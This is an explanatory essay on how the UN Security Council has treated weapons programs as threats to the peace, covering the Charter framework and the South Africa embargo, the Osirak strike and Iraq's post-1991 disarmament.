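# Security Council Determinations That Weapons Programs Threaten International Peace

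## What a threat to the peace is, and how it differs from an armed attack

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The UN Charter, the organization's 1945 founding treaty, allows the Council to impose duties on all 193 member states, including those that object. Since 1977 the Council has used that power against certain weapons programs, treating them as threats to international peace without calling them armed attacks.

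Those cases all raise the question of what other states may lawfully do when a state builds something dangerous but has attacked no one. Acting alone, they can protest, negotiate or stop trading. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, noted in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* that a state need not continue particular trade relations unless a treaty or another legal duty requires it. States acting alone can almost never use force. Through the Council, they can go much further, and on much weaker evidence of danger, provided that no permanent member vetoes the decision. The same Charter articles would govern any attempt to bring AI systems capable of mass harm before the Council.

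### The ban on force and its two exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter obliges members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. But in the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held that international law does not limit any sovereign state's armaments, except through rules that the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise". The United States had mined Nicaraguan ports and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court dismissed as irrelevant one of the US complaints, that Nicaragua's militarization was excessive and proved its aggressive intent.

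A state that develops a terrible weapon may be breaking a treaty, but it is not attacking anyone merely by developing it. A Council decision that restricts a state's weapons seems to fit the Court's exception for limits the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise," because every UN member has accepted the Charter, and with it the duty to carry out the Council's decisions.

The ban on force has two exceptions. The Council can authorize force under Chapter VII of the Charter (Articles 39 to 51), and a state can defend itself under Article 51 if an armed attack occurs.

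### Chapter VII in order

Before using its Chapter VII powers, the Security Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". Lawyers call this an Article 39 determination. The Council then makes recommendations or decides on measures. A threat to the peace is the least serious of the three situations, but it is enough for the Council to use any of its Chapter VII powers, including military force.

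Article 40 lets the Council call on the parties to comply with provisional measures, such as a ceasefire or a halt to some activity, before it decides on stronger measures. Provisional measures do not prejudge anyone's rights or claims. Whether they are binding has long been disputed, but either way the Council must "duly take account" of a failure to comply.

Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. It gives the cutting of economic relations, transport and communications, and diplomatic ties as examples, but the list is not exhaustive. In Tadić, discussed below, the defendant argued that the Council could not set up a criminal court under Article 41 because courts are not among the examples. The judges answered that the article requires only that a measure not involve force. On that reading, Article 41 allows the Council to order inspections or the handover of documents, just as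 it allows a trade embargo.

Article 42 allows the Council to use force "by air, sea, or land forces" if it considers that sanctions "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The words "would be inadequate" mean that the Council has to consider milder measures but does not have to try them first. The drafters expected member states to place troops at the Council's disposal through special agreements under Article 43. No state ever concluded one, and the Council has instead authorized willing states to act on its behalf.

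Under Article 25 of the Charter, members agree "to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, their Charter obligations prevail over those under any other international agreement. The Court applied both articles in 1992, in a dispute over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya relied on the Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against aircraft, to resist handing over two suspects, but the Council had imposed measures on Libya in Resolution 748. At that preliminary stage, the Court considered that the duty to carry out the resolution prevailed over the treaty. Wood and Sthoeger (2022), in *The Legal Nature of the Security Council*, treat this as a plain reading of Articles 25 and 103. They add a point from the UN's International Law Commission that the lower-ranking rule does not become void and gives way only to the extent of the conflict.

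The Council's voting rule, Article 27(3), requires nine affirmative votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member can block a resolution by voting against it, which is the veto, but not by abstaining. The same paragraph requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council acts under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

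Delegates foresaw this problem at the San Francisco conference of 1945, which settled the Charter's text. The Netherlands worried that the Council would be unable to act if one of its permanent members was the threat. France, which was about to receive a veto, proposed that if the Council failed to reach a decision, members would keep the right to act as they thought necessary "in the interest of peace, right and justice". The conference did not accept the amendment, as Spijkers (2011) records in *The United Nations and the Evolution of Global Values*. The best short answer to the claim that a deadlocked Council frees states to enforce the peace themselves is that governments considered that rule and left it out of the Charter.

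### What counts as an armed attack

Article 51 preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", even if the Council has not acted. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and the state must immediately report to the Council any measures it takes in self-defense.

The Charter does not define an armed attack either, but in its *Nicaragua* judgment the International Court of Justice set a test based on how serious the use of force is. The court distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from lesser forms, which are unlawful but do not trigger Article 51. The distinction depends on an operation's "scale and effects", and the court gave a "mere frontier incident" as an example of a lesser form. A government can commit an armed attack by sending armed bands across a border if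 the operation is large enough, but not by only giving rebels weapons or logistical support, although that may break other rules.

The Court also held that another state may join in the defense only if the victim has declared itself attacked and asked for help. No state may invoke collective self-defense on its own assessment alone. Any response must also be necessary and proportionate. These conditions are hard to meet for a government alarmed by a weapons program, because no operation has taken place whose scale could be measured, and there is usually no victim to ask for help.

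The Court expressly gave no view on self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, since neither side had raised the point. Discussion of that question usually starts with the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying rebels in Upper Canada. In December 1837, a force from the Canadian side crossed into the United States at night, drove off the ship's crew and set it on fire. In the diplomatic exchange that followed, the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming" and left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The tribunal that tried the Nazi leadership at Nuremberg later reaffirmed this formula.

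Lawyers still disagree about whether the customary right to strike first against an imminent attack survived the Charter. Some read "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 literally and hold that a state must wait for the attack. Others think the article preserved the older right. The disagreement matters a great deal when missiles are on the launch pad. It matters less for a weapons program, because preventive force, meaning force against a danger that may develop later, seems unlawful on both readings. A program that might yield a bomb in three years leaves plenty of time for deliberation, so an attack is not yet imminent.

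| | Threat to the peace (Article 39) | Armed attack (Article 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Security Council, with nine votes in favor and no permanent member against | The attacked state, in the first instance; its helpers need its declaration and its request |
| What must have happened | Nothing violent; the Council must find that a threat exists | Force grave enough in its scale and effects |
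| How near the danger must be | The Charter sets no limit | The attack has begun or, on the wider reading, is imminent in the *Caroline* sense |
| What response is allowed | Recommendations, provisional demands, sanctions, or force that the Council authorizes | Necessary and proportionate force, until the Council has taken the necessary measures |
| Who reviews it | No court has a general power of review; some have examined resolutions in the course of other cases | The Council, on the state's own report, and the International Court of Justice where it has jurisdiction |

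The same events can be both a threat to the peace and an armed attack. When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Security Council recognized an armed attack and recommended that members help repel it.

### Why the Charter has no definition

Some delegations at San Francisco wanted the Charter to define a threat to the peace. Iran argued that because the measures in what became Articles 41 and 42 were severe, states needed to know what conduct would trigger them. It proposed that any threat to a member's "territorial integrity or independence" should count as a threat to the peace. Bolivia and several others pressed for a definition of aggression, or at least a list of aggressive acts, but none of the proposals satisfied everyone.

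The recorded reasons for leaving these terms undefined concern aggression more than threats. The French delegate Joseph Paul-Boncour, who reported for the committee on enforcement, explained that modern methods of war made a complete definition of aggression very difficult. Any list would have gaps that an aggressor could exploit, and the Council would tend to take unlisted acts less seriously. It might also feel obliged to use force too early in response to listed acts. The committee therefore left the whole decision to the Council, for threats to the peace as well as for breaches and aggression.

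According to Spijkers, the Iranian and Bolivian proposals made Council measures look like punishment for breaking a legal rule, whereas the Council can also be seen as a police force that keeps order. Punishment requires that people know the offense in advance, but a police officer who clears a street because a wall is about to collapse does not need to show that the owner broke the law. Spijkers thinks the drafters were thinking mainly of punishment and deterrence, but the text they adopted fits the police model better, and that model allows the Council to act against a weapons program that breaks no treaty.

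Because the Charter does not define a threat to the peace, the Security Council has been able to broaden the concept. *Interpretation of Article 39 of the UN Charter (Threat to the Peace)* (De la Serna Galván, 2011) describes how the Council extended it after the Cold War to civil wars, human rights violations and terrorism. A threat also does not have to come from one named country. Wood and Sthoeger argue that breaches of the peace and acts of aggression are likely to be specific events, but that nothing in Article 39 limits threats in the same way. Their reading supports the Council's practice of imposing general, open-ended duties on all states, which critics call Council legislation.

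### How free the Council is

The leading judicial statement on the limits came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Council set up under Chapter VII in 1993 to try war crimes. Duško Tadić, one of the accused, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The trial chamber refused to examine this argument, but the appeals chamber took it up in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), reasoning that any court must be able to satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction.

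The judges wrote that, among the situations in Article 39, an act of aggression is easier to determine by a legal test, while a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept". The Council has very wide discretion to find such a threat. But a treaty created the Council and gave it specific powers, and neither the text nor the spirit of the Charter leaves it unbound by law (*legibus solutus*). At the very least, its findings must stay within the Charter's Purposes and Principles in Articles 1 and 2.

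This passage settled rather little, although people often quote it as if it had settled the matter. The judges did not need it to decide the case, because Yugoslavia had been in armed conflict for years and, by settled practice, even a civil war could count as a threat to the peace. The ICTY cited the Congo, Liberia and Somalia as examples. Tadić had also stopped contesting the finding by the time of the appeal. The judges did not discuss a weapons program in a country at peace, which would be a harder test.

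Other scholars deny that the Council's enforcement powers have any legal limits. The article that de la Serna Galván cites for this view, by Gabriël Oosthuizen, has "playing the devil's advocate" in its title, so it may overstate its author's view. The argument still has some force. The Charter does not list what the Council may not do under Chapter VII, and Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of a state's domestic affairs, makes an exception for enforcement measures.

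De la Serna Galván replies by citing Article 24(2), which requires the Council to "act in accordance with the Purposes and Principles" of the UN. On this view, the Council is also subject to general international law and to *jus cogens*, the small class of rules that no state may set aside, and it must interpret "threat to the peace" like any other treaty term, in good faith, by its ordinary meaning, and in light of the treaty's purpose.

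This second view is the better reading of the text, because it would be odd to write Article 24(2) into a treaty and mean nothing by it. But it may not restrain the Council much in practice. The UN's first purpose, in Article 1(1), is to take collective measures "for the prevention and removal of threats to the peace", so a Council that acts against something it has called a threat is, by its own account, pursuing the UN's purposes. The phrase "justice and international law" in the same paragraph applies, grammatically, to the peaceful settlement of disputes and not to collective measures. An outright abuse would breach these limits, but a doubtful judgment about a program's danger probably would not.

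Another question is who would enforce these limits. The International Court of Justice has disclaimed any power of judicial review over UN organs, though it has considered objections to resolutions when a case required it. European courts have faced the question because the European Union implemented the Council's asset freezes through its own regulations. A lower EU court held that it could test the resolutions only against *jus cogens*. The EU's highest court then avoided the problem by reviewing the regulations under EU law alone. The ICTY had observed that the wider the Council's discretion, the less room a court has to review its actions, short of a "manifest contradiction" with the Purposes and Principles.

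That leaves politics as the main restraint. Wood, who advised a permanent member as the British Foreign Office's chief lawyer, is not skeptical of the Council's powers. But Wood and Sthoeger warn that if the Council uses those powers without good cause, states may stop complying, even if they are legally required to.

### How to read a resolution

The wording of each resolution matters because so much depends on what the Council has found and ordered. Most Chapter VII resolutions follow one pattern, and Resolution 827 of May 25, 1993, which set up the Yugoslavia tribunal, is a clear example.

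The resolution begins with a preamble, a series of unnumbered paragraphs in which the Council recalls earlier resolutions, expresses alarm at reports of atrocities, and explains its reasons for acting. The preamble imposes no duties. The Article 39 determination usually appears there, and in this resolution it reads: "Determining that this situation continues to constitute a threat to international peace and security". Diplomats choose this wording carefully, because softer phrases such as "concerned" or "gravely concerned" are not determinations.

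The last line before a resolution's numbered paragraphs gives the legal basis, "Acting under Chapter VII". Sometimes the Council also cites a particular article, such as Article 41, which signals measures short of force. Resolution 827 cited no particular article, so the Tadić judges had to work out that the tribunal it created belonged under Article 41.

The numbered, operative paragraphs contain the orders, and the verb that opens each one is the best guide to its force. In Resolution 827 the Council "decides" to establish the tribunal and "decides" that all states shall cooperate with it, and both paragraphs are binding. It only "urges" states to contribute money and staff, so a state that sends nothing breaks no obligation. "Demands" is normally an order when the Council is acting under Chapter VII. The force of "calls upon" is harder to determine, because the Charter uses the phrase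 both in Article 40, where the binding effect is in dispute, and in Article 41, where the Council tells members to apply sanctions.

The verbs in a resolution do not always settle its meaning. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice advised looking at the resolution's terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invokes and the surrounding circumstances. The European Court of Human Rights also presumes that the Council does not intend to make states violate basic human rights unless it uses clear and explicit language.

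The Council's pronouncements on law or fact need to be read with the same care, because only some of them are binding. In 1969 it decided that South Africa's continued occupation of Namibia violated Namibia's territorial integrity, and members had to accept that decision. In 1985 it condemned an Israeli attack on Tunisia and considered that Tunisia had a right to reparations. Wood and Sthoeger regard the statement about reparations as a non-binding legal determination, which a court would take seriously but could depart from.

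De la Serna Galván holds that the Council cannot impose sanctions or use force without an Article 39 determination, so a resolution that omits one invites a challenge. If a resolution does not cite Chapter VII, a paragraph that begins with "decides" may still bind states under Article 25, as the Court held in the Namibia opinion, but a government that does not want to comply has more grounds to dispute it. A presidential statement, which all Council members agree on and the Council's president reads out, is not a resolution and cannot by itself impose sanctions.

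## South Africa and the Osirak strike, 1977 to 1981

In 1977 the Security Council treated South Africa's acquisition of weapons as a threat to the peace and imposed a binding arms embargo. In 1981 it unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, which Israel called self-defense.

The Council rarely took binding measures against weapons programs at the time. Cold War rivalry kept disarmament out of the Council for most of the UN's first forty years, according to *The Security Council's Role in Disarmament and Arms Control* (2009), a study by the independent research group Security Council Report. *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Mutalov, 2025) identifies South Africa as the only Cold War case in which the Council took restrictive measures against a state seeking nuclear weapons. Apartheid, the system of racial rule by South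 Africa's white minority, probably explains why the permanent members could agree in this case.

### The finding against South Africa

On October 31, 1977, the UN Security Council (1977) unanimously demanded that South Africa abolish apartheid and ensure majority rule. It warned that the government's repression would "certainly lead to violent conflict" but imposed no sanctions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed three stronger drafts the same day. On November 4, all fifteen members voted for a compromise, Resolution 418, which imposed the first mandatory sanctions against a UN member state.

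In the resolution's first numbered paragraph, the Council determined that "the acquisition by South Africa of arms and related matériel" was a threat to "the maintenance of international peace and security". It made this finding "having regard to the policies and acts of the South African Government".

The Council identified South Africa's acquisition of arms as the threat. Many governments were buying the same rifles and vehicles in 1977, but South Africa's "policies and acts" set it apart. The preamble lists apartheid, a military build-up, "persistent acts of aggression" against neighboring states, and the killing of protesters, including schoolchildren. Although the preamble refers to aggression, the Council found only a threat to the peace under Article 39, which was enough for an embargo.

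Nuclear weapons appear once in the preamble to Resolution 418, where the Council is "gravely concerned that South Africa is at the threshold of producing nuclear weapons". That summer the Soviet Union had warned other governments that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert. The Council's statement expresses concern and is not a determination. The finding of a threat to the peace rests mainly on apartheid and the raids, and would stand without that statement. The resolution is therefore good authority for treating arms in the hands of a particular government as a threat to the peace, but much weaker authority for treating a nuclear program by itself as one.

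The embargo covered weapons, ammunition, military vehicles, paramilitary police equipment and spare parts, and barred new licenses to make them. The Council only called on states to review existing contracts and licenses "with a view to terminating them". Paragraph 4 forbids "any co-operation with South Africa in the manufacture and development of nuclear weapons", and is binding because it opens with "decides". It does not expressly cover civilian reactors or fuel.

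All these duties fell on South Africa's suppliers. The Council did not order South Africa itself to stop its nuclear work, admit inspectors or give anything up. Fry (2008) argues in *Dionysian Disarmament* that the Council's practice has widened collective security, which traditionally dealt with breaches of the peace, to cover "the mere possession of certain weapons". Resolution 418 was only a partial step toward that wider role, since it tried to keep weapons from South Africa without requiring it to disarm.

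### What became of South Africa's bombs

South Africa went on to build six nuclear devices, the number Mutalov gives, and then became the first state to dismantle a nuclear arsenal it had built itself. It disarmed before the transition to majority rule, although Mutalov places the disarmament afterward. In 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the country had built six devices and destroyed them all. The first election open to all South Africans followed in April 1994.

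The embargo did not stop South Africa from building nuclear weapons. The country mined and enriched its own uranium, so a ban on foreign help could not cut off the essential material. EBSCO's *United Nations Imposes an Arms Embargo on South Africa* notes that its conventional arms industry was also largely self-sufficient by 1977, which limited the embargo's immediate effect. It is uncertain whether every state obeyed the nuclear clause. Iraq's foreign minister told the Council in 1981, citing press reports, that South Africa was Israel's main partner in a secret nuclear weapons program and that the two had jointly tested a device off the South African coast in 1979. He was arguing a case against Israel, and the White House had said that a flash detected there was probably not nuclear.

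There is little reason to credit the embargo with the dismantling of the bombs either. De Klerk attributed the decision to the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola, the settlement in Namibia and the end of the Cold War, which had reduced the danger the bombs were meant to deter. His government also had other reasons, as it was about to negotiate away its own power. By then many other sanctions were adding to the pressure, and nobody has managed to isolate the embargo's effect. The embargo may have made South Africa's weapons more expensive and deepened the country's isolation, and it gave the Council a model. In December 1977, in Resolution 421, the Council set up a committee of all its members to gather information on compliance and look for ways to tighten the embargo.

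### Israel's case for bombing Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor at Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear center near Baghdad. The raid killed several Iraqis and a French technician. Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, defended the raid five days later at the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981).

Blum started with Iraq's hostility. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948, 1967 and 1973, had never signed an armistice, and considered itself still at war. Its leaders denied that Israel was a state.

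Blum then argued that Iraq was seeking a bomb. In 1974 it had asked for a type of reactor designed to make plutonium in quantity. When the supplier refused, Iraq accepted a research reactor but insisted on weapons-grade fuel, enriched to 93 percent, and turned down a lower grade. It was to receive about 80 kilograms of this fuel. It had also bought laboratories that could extract plutonium from used fuel. Blum said Iraq could have had a weapons capability by the mid-1980s, with three or four bombs made from the reactor fuel or one plutonium bomb a year. He added that an oil exporter did not need nuclear energy.

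Blum said diplomacy had failed. Israel had pressed the European suppliers to stop and had raised the matter in the General Assembly, without result. He said the reactor was weeks from starting up, and that bombing it once it was running would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens of thousands of people or more. Israel therefore had to strike at once or give up the option, he argued.

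Blum concluded from these steps that Israel had exercised its "inherent and natural right to self-defence" under both general international law and Article 51.

The argument about the start-up date is the strongest part of this case, since waiting would have made a later strike far deadlier. But it changes what imminence means. The *Caroline* formula bases urgency on an attack that is about to happen, whereas Blum based it on Israel soon losing the chance to strike with few casualties. The Iraqi attack was still years away and depended on Iraq first building a bomb and then choosing to use it.

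Blum's main legal authority did not support him either. He quoted Humphrey Waldock, by then president of the International Court of Justice, who had written in 1952 that it would be "a travesty of the purposes of the Charter" to make a state wait for a "perhaps fatal blow". At the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), on June 19, an Iraqi delegate read out the sentences Blum had omitted. In them Waldock said that states have an "imperative duty" to refer a grave menace to the UN, and may strike first only if UN action is obstructed, delayed or inadequate and an attack is "manifestly imminent". Blum had described appeals to suppliers and to the General Assembly, but no request that the Council act.

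### The Council's answer

On June 19, 1981, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487*. The Council strongly condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations" and called on Israel to refrain from future attacks or threats of them. It also recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress".

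The Council described the air raid as the danger to peace and expressed no concern about the reactor. Its only demand about nuclear facilities was a call for Israel to place its own under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspections and accounting by which the agency checks that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

Resolution 487 was nevertheless much weaker than Resolution 418. The Council said it was "deeply concerned" about a danger to peace, but it did not make an Article 39 determination, cite Chapter VII or impose sanctions. Uganda had wanted both sanctions and a finding of aggression. Iraq's foreign minister blamed the threat of an American veto for the absence of both, though Ireland, which also condemned the raid, had doubted that sanctions would be wise.

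The Council did not explain in the resolution why Israel's self-defense claim failed. It quoted the ban on force in Article 2(4) and did not mention Article 51. Council members gave differing reasons in their speeches.

Several states rejected Israel's claim of self-defense because no armed attack had occurred. Spain told the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981) that Article 51 allows self-defense only in response to an armed attack, and that a right of preventive action would let a state act as "judge, party and policeman" toward another. Mexico said the Charter had "definitively abolished" the concept of preventive war. Uganda could recall no occasion when the Council had accepted a plea of self-defense without a prior armed attack.

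Other speakers applied the *Caroline* test to the raid and found no imminent danger. The United Kingdom saw no "instant or overwhelming necessity". Uganda noted that Israel's leaders had spoken of months of planning and rehearsal, which was inconsistent with an emergency that left no time to deliberate. At the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981), Sierra Leone quoted Israel's own 1951 position that self-defense is untenable where no armed attack "has taken place or is imminent".

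Ireland made this objection most carefully. It argued that Israel had assumed Iraq would secretly build a bomb within three to five years and then use it on Israel, and had claimed a right to strike immediately based on those two predictions. Ireland called this self-defense "against all possible future dangers, subjectively assessed". It added that by the same logic Iraq would have the right to bomb Israel, which many governments believed already had nuclear weapons.

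Many delegations also pointed to the safeguards. Iraq had joined the NPT and Israel had not. Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that his inspectors had last visited in January 1981 and had accounted for all the nuclear material, including the 12 kilograms of reactor fuel delivered so far. To make enough plutonium for a bomb in a year, Iraq would have had to surround the reactor core with a blanket of uranium, which an inspector could see with the naked eye.

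This was good evidence that Iraq had not diverted anything, but it showed little about what Iraq intended. Safeguards detect diversion but cannot physically stop it, and a state may leave the NPT on three months' notice. Japan concluded only that if Israel doubted the inspectors, it should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA.

The United States gave the narrowest reason. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the American judgment rested on Israel's failure "to exhaust peaceful means for the resolution of this dispute".

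### What the condemnation proves

Some lawyers read Resolution 487 as a rejection of all preventive force, while others think the Council rejected only the Osirak strike, on its particular facts. The broad reading fits what Spain and Mexico said, as well as the demand that Israel refrain from "any such acts" in the future. But the fifteen members that voted for the resolution did not all reason that way. Under Kirkpatrick's reasoning, a state that had truly run out of peaceful options might be allowed to strike, even at a distant danger, and the United States could have vetoed the resolution.

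The British position falls in between. Its test of instant and overwhelming necessity would allow a state to strike first against an imminent attack, but not to bomb a reactor like Osirak. Most of the legal reasons given in the debate therefore rule out preventive force, though they differ on imminent attacks. The safeguards argument, by contrast, depends on Iraq's good record and would not protect a state that had expelled its inspectors. Such a state could still rely on the other two objections.

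The British and Irish delegates both raised and denied a rumor that governments condemned the raid in public but welcomed it in private. Even if the rumor was true of some governments, it would not help Israel's legal case much, because no Council member was willing to defend the raid as lawful self-defense. Osirak is strong evidence against a right to bomb an inspected reactor years before it could yield a weapon, but weaker evidence about a right to strike when an attack is closer.

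### Did the strike slow Iraq down?

Governments disagreed about the raid's practical effect from the start. Blum said that Israel had halted a "fatal process". The British ambassador disputed this, saying that his government did not believe Iraq could make fissile material for weapons. Lebanon's delegate read the Council a *New York Times* editorial predicting that the raid might delay one country's project but would not "arrest the march of technology to the Middle East".

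The case that the strike helped is that Iraq lost its most advanced source of plutonium, never replaced Osirak, and still had no bomb ten years later. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, later thanked the commander of the Israeli air force for making that war easier.

The opposing case draws on the discovery by inspectors, after the war, of a large secret uranium enrichment program. In 1981 the French ambassador had told the Council that a country wanting a bomb had simpler methods than a reactor like Osirak, and he named uranium enrichment as one of two. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the program grew from about 400 people to 7,000 after the raid. Hamza is a doubtful witness, because some of his later claims about Iraqi weapons proved false. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using new Iraqi sources,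 reached a similar conclusion in 2011. She found that the attack set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path.

Her account fits the evidence on both sides better than either simple story. Nobody can know whether Iraq would have diverted Osirak's fuel or plutonium if Israel had not bombed the reactor, but it would have had to do so in a building where French technicians worked and IAEA inspectors visited. After the raid, Iraq pursued the bomb at sites it hid from both the inspectors and the French.

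## Iraq's disarmament, the South Asian tests and the 2003 war, 1991 to 2004

Ten years after Israel bombed Osirak, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological programs. By then it had much stronger grounds, because Iraq had invaded and occupied Kuwait on August 2, 1990. The Council found a breach of international peace and security that same day, in Resolution 660. On November 29, in Resolution 678, it authorized states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means", the usual diplomatic phrase for force, if Iraq had not left by January 15, 1991. Twelve members voted in favor, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February.

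### The terms of the ceasefire

The UN Security Council set the peace terms on April 3, 1991, in *Resolution 687*. Twelve members voted for it, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq had to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of its chemical and biological weapons and of all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. It had to hand its weapon-usable nuclear material to the IAEA, promise never to develop or acquire any of these weapons again, and submit to inspection and long-term monitoring. The order covered research and development facilities as well as factories and stockpiles.

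The Council expected to disarm Iraq quickly. Iraq had fifteen days to declare its weapons and their locations. The Secretary-General had forty-five days to draw up a plan for the chemical, biological and missile work, and the inspectors would have another forty-five days to carry it out.

Sanctions were meant to keep Iraq cooperating. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. This required a Council decision, so any permanent member could keep the ban in place with its veto. In 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, publicly rejected the view that compliance on weapons should be enough to lift sanctions, which gave Iraq less reason to comply.

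Resolution 687 was the strongest disarmament order the Council had given, and Mutalov treats it as the first time the Council took on enforcing non-proliferation treaties. But it is weak precedent for acting against a weapons program alone, because reports of a secret nuclear program were only one of the Council's concerns. In the preamble, the Council also cited the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's earlier use of chemical weapons, its threats to use them again and its unprovoked missile attacks. Fry sees the resolution as the start of a link between breaking the ban on force and having to disarm, and compares its terms to those imposed on Germany after the First World War. A government that has attacked nobody could fairly argue that its case is different.

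Iraq accepted the disarmament terms on April 6, 1991, which makes it less clear that the Council imposed them. Fry thinks it did, because a man who leaves a bar when the bouncer threatens him has not left voluntarily, and because Article 25 of the Charter would have bound Iraq even if it had refused. That seems right, but it addresses only whether the Council may coerce a state to disarm, not how little provocation would be enough.

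### Inspectors in Iraq

The Council divided the work between the IAEA, which handled nuclear matters, and the new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which handled everything else. UNSCOM at first had a permanent staff of only twenty to twenty-five and relied on experts and surveillance equipment lent by governments. Its inspectors compared Iraq's declarations with what they saw on the ground and could name further sites to visit. They then destroyed prohibited items or watched Iraqis do it.

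Inspections began in May 1991, and by June Iraq was refusing access to two suspected nuclear sites. In August, in Resolution 707, the Council condemned Iraq's violations and ordered it to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. Fry points out that this order suspended Iraq's right under the NPT to peaceful nuclear energy. The Council could do this because Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties. Later that year, Iraqi forces held a team of thirty-seven inspectors from twenty-two countries in a car park in a dispute over documents the team had seized.

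UNSCOM's tally of what it destroyed or saw destroyed includes 48 operational long-range missiles, 30 chemical warheads for missiles, more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and over 3,000 tonnes of ingredients for making it. The IAEA had removed the last known weapon-usable nuclear material by February 1994. The biological program took longest to find. Iraq kept denying that it had made biological weapons until Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan in 1995. Inspectors demolished the main production plant, Al Hakam, the following year.

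Iraq had meanwhile made its own position much worse by secretly destroying a large part of its undeclared stocks in the summer of 1991, without the required international supervision, and keeping poor records. When it later said that the weapons no longer existed, inspectors could not confirm this, and gaps in its accounts looked like signs of hidden stockpiles.

From 1996, Iraq again restricted inspectors' access. The Council demanded cooperation in successive resolutions and banned travel by some Iraqi officials in 1997, with little effect. On October 31, 1998, Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM. In December, the United States and the United Kingdom bombed Iraqi targets for four days without express authorization from the Council. No weapons inspectors from UNSCOM or its successor worked in Iraq for almost four years afterward.

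That successor was the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which the Council created in December 1999. UNSCOM's dependence on foreign experts had damaged its reputation, and the press reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used it to spy on Iraq. UNMOVIC's head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, therefore made his inspectors UN employees, who would receive intelligence from governments but give none back. Iraq did not let them in until late 2002, when American and British forces were gathering in the Gulf.

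Security Council Report calls the Iraqi inspection system innovative and "ultimately effective". The tonnage destroyed supports that judgment. But the inspectors worked under conditions that would be hard to reproduce. Iraq had just lost a war, its export income depended on their findings, and foreign aircraft patrolled parts of its airspace.

### The 1992 declaration on proliferation

On January 31, 1992, while UNSCOM was still in its first year, the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government, with the British prime minister, John Major, presiding. In the resulting statement, issued as the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), the members declared that the proliferation of any weapon of mass destruction "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". They had never before said this about a whole class of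 weapons, without naming a country.

They also committed themselves to preventing the spread of technology connected with "the research for or production of such weapons", and to acting against that spread where appropriate. They promised "appropriate measures" if the IAEA notified them of violations.

The passage on technology extends the members' concern to research, well before anyone has a weapon. But the members did not call research a threat, and they mentioned technology only in connection with weapons of mass destruction. Their promise to prevent the spread of this technology put no duty on any other state.

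At a press conference that day, Major said that the text's polite language contained "a hard cutting edge" and placed proliferation firmly within the Council's business (John Major Archive, *Mr Major's Joint Press Conference with UN Secretary General*, 1992). When a reporter suggested that India's prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, had disagreed with the section on nuclear weapons, Major replied that Rao had agreed to the whole document and had only wanted to add to it.

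Legally, the statement is much weaker than Major made it sound. It is a presidential statement, so it could not impose sanctions, and the members did not invoke Chapter VII or order any action. The wording is close to that of an Article 39 determination, but a presidential statement is the wrong kind of document for one. The members also used the word "threats" loosely. Earlier in the same text they declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological sources of instability had "become threats to peace and security", which hardly anyone would read as making poverty a ground for an embargo, and they left those problems to the UN membership as a whole.

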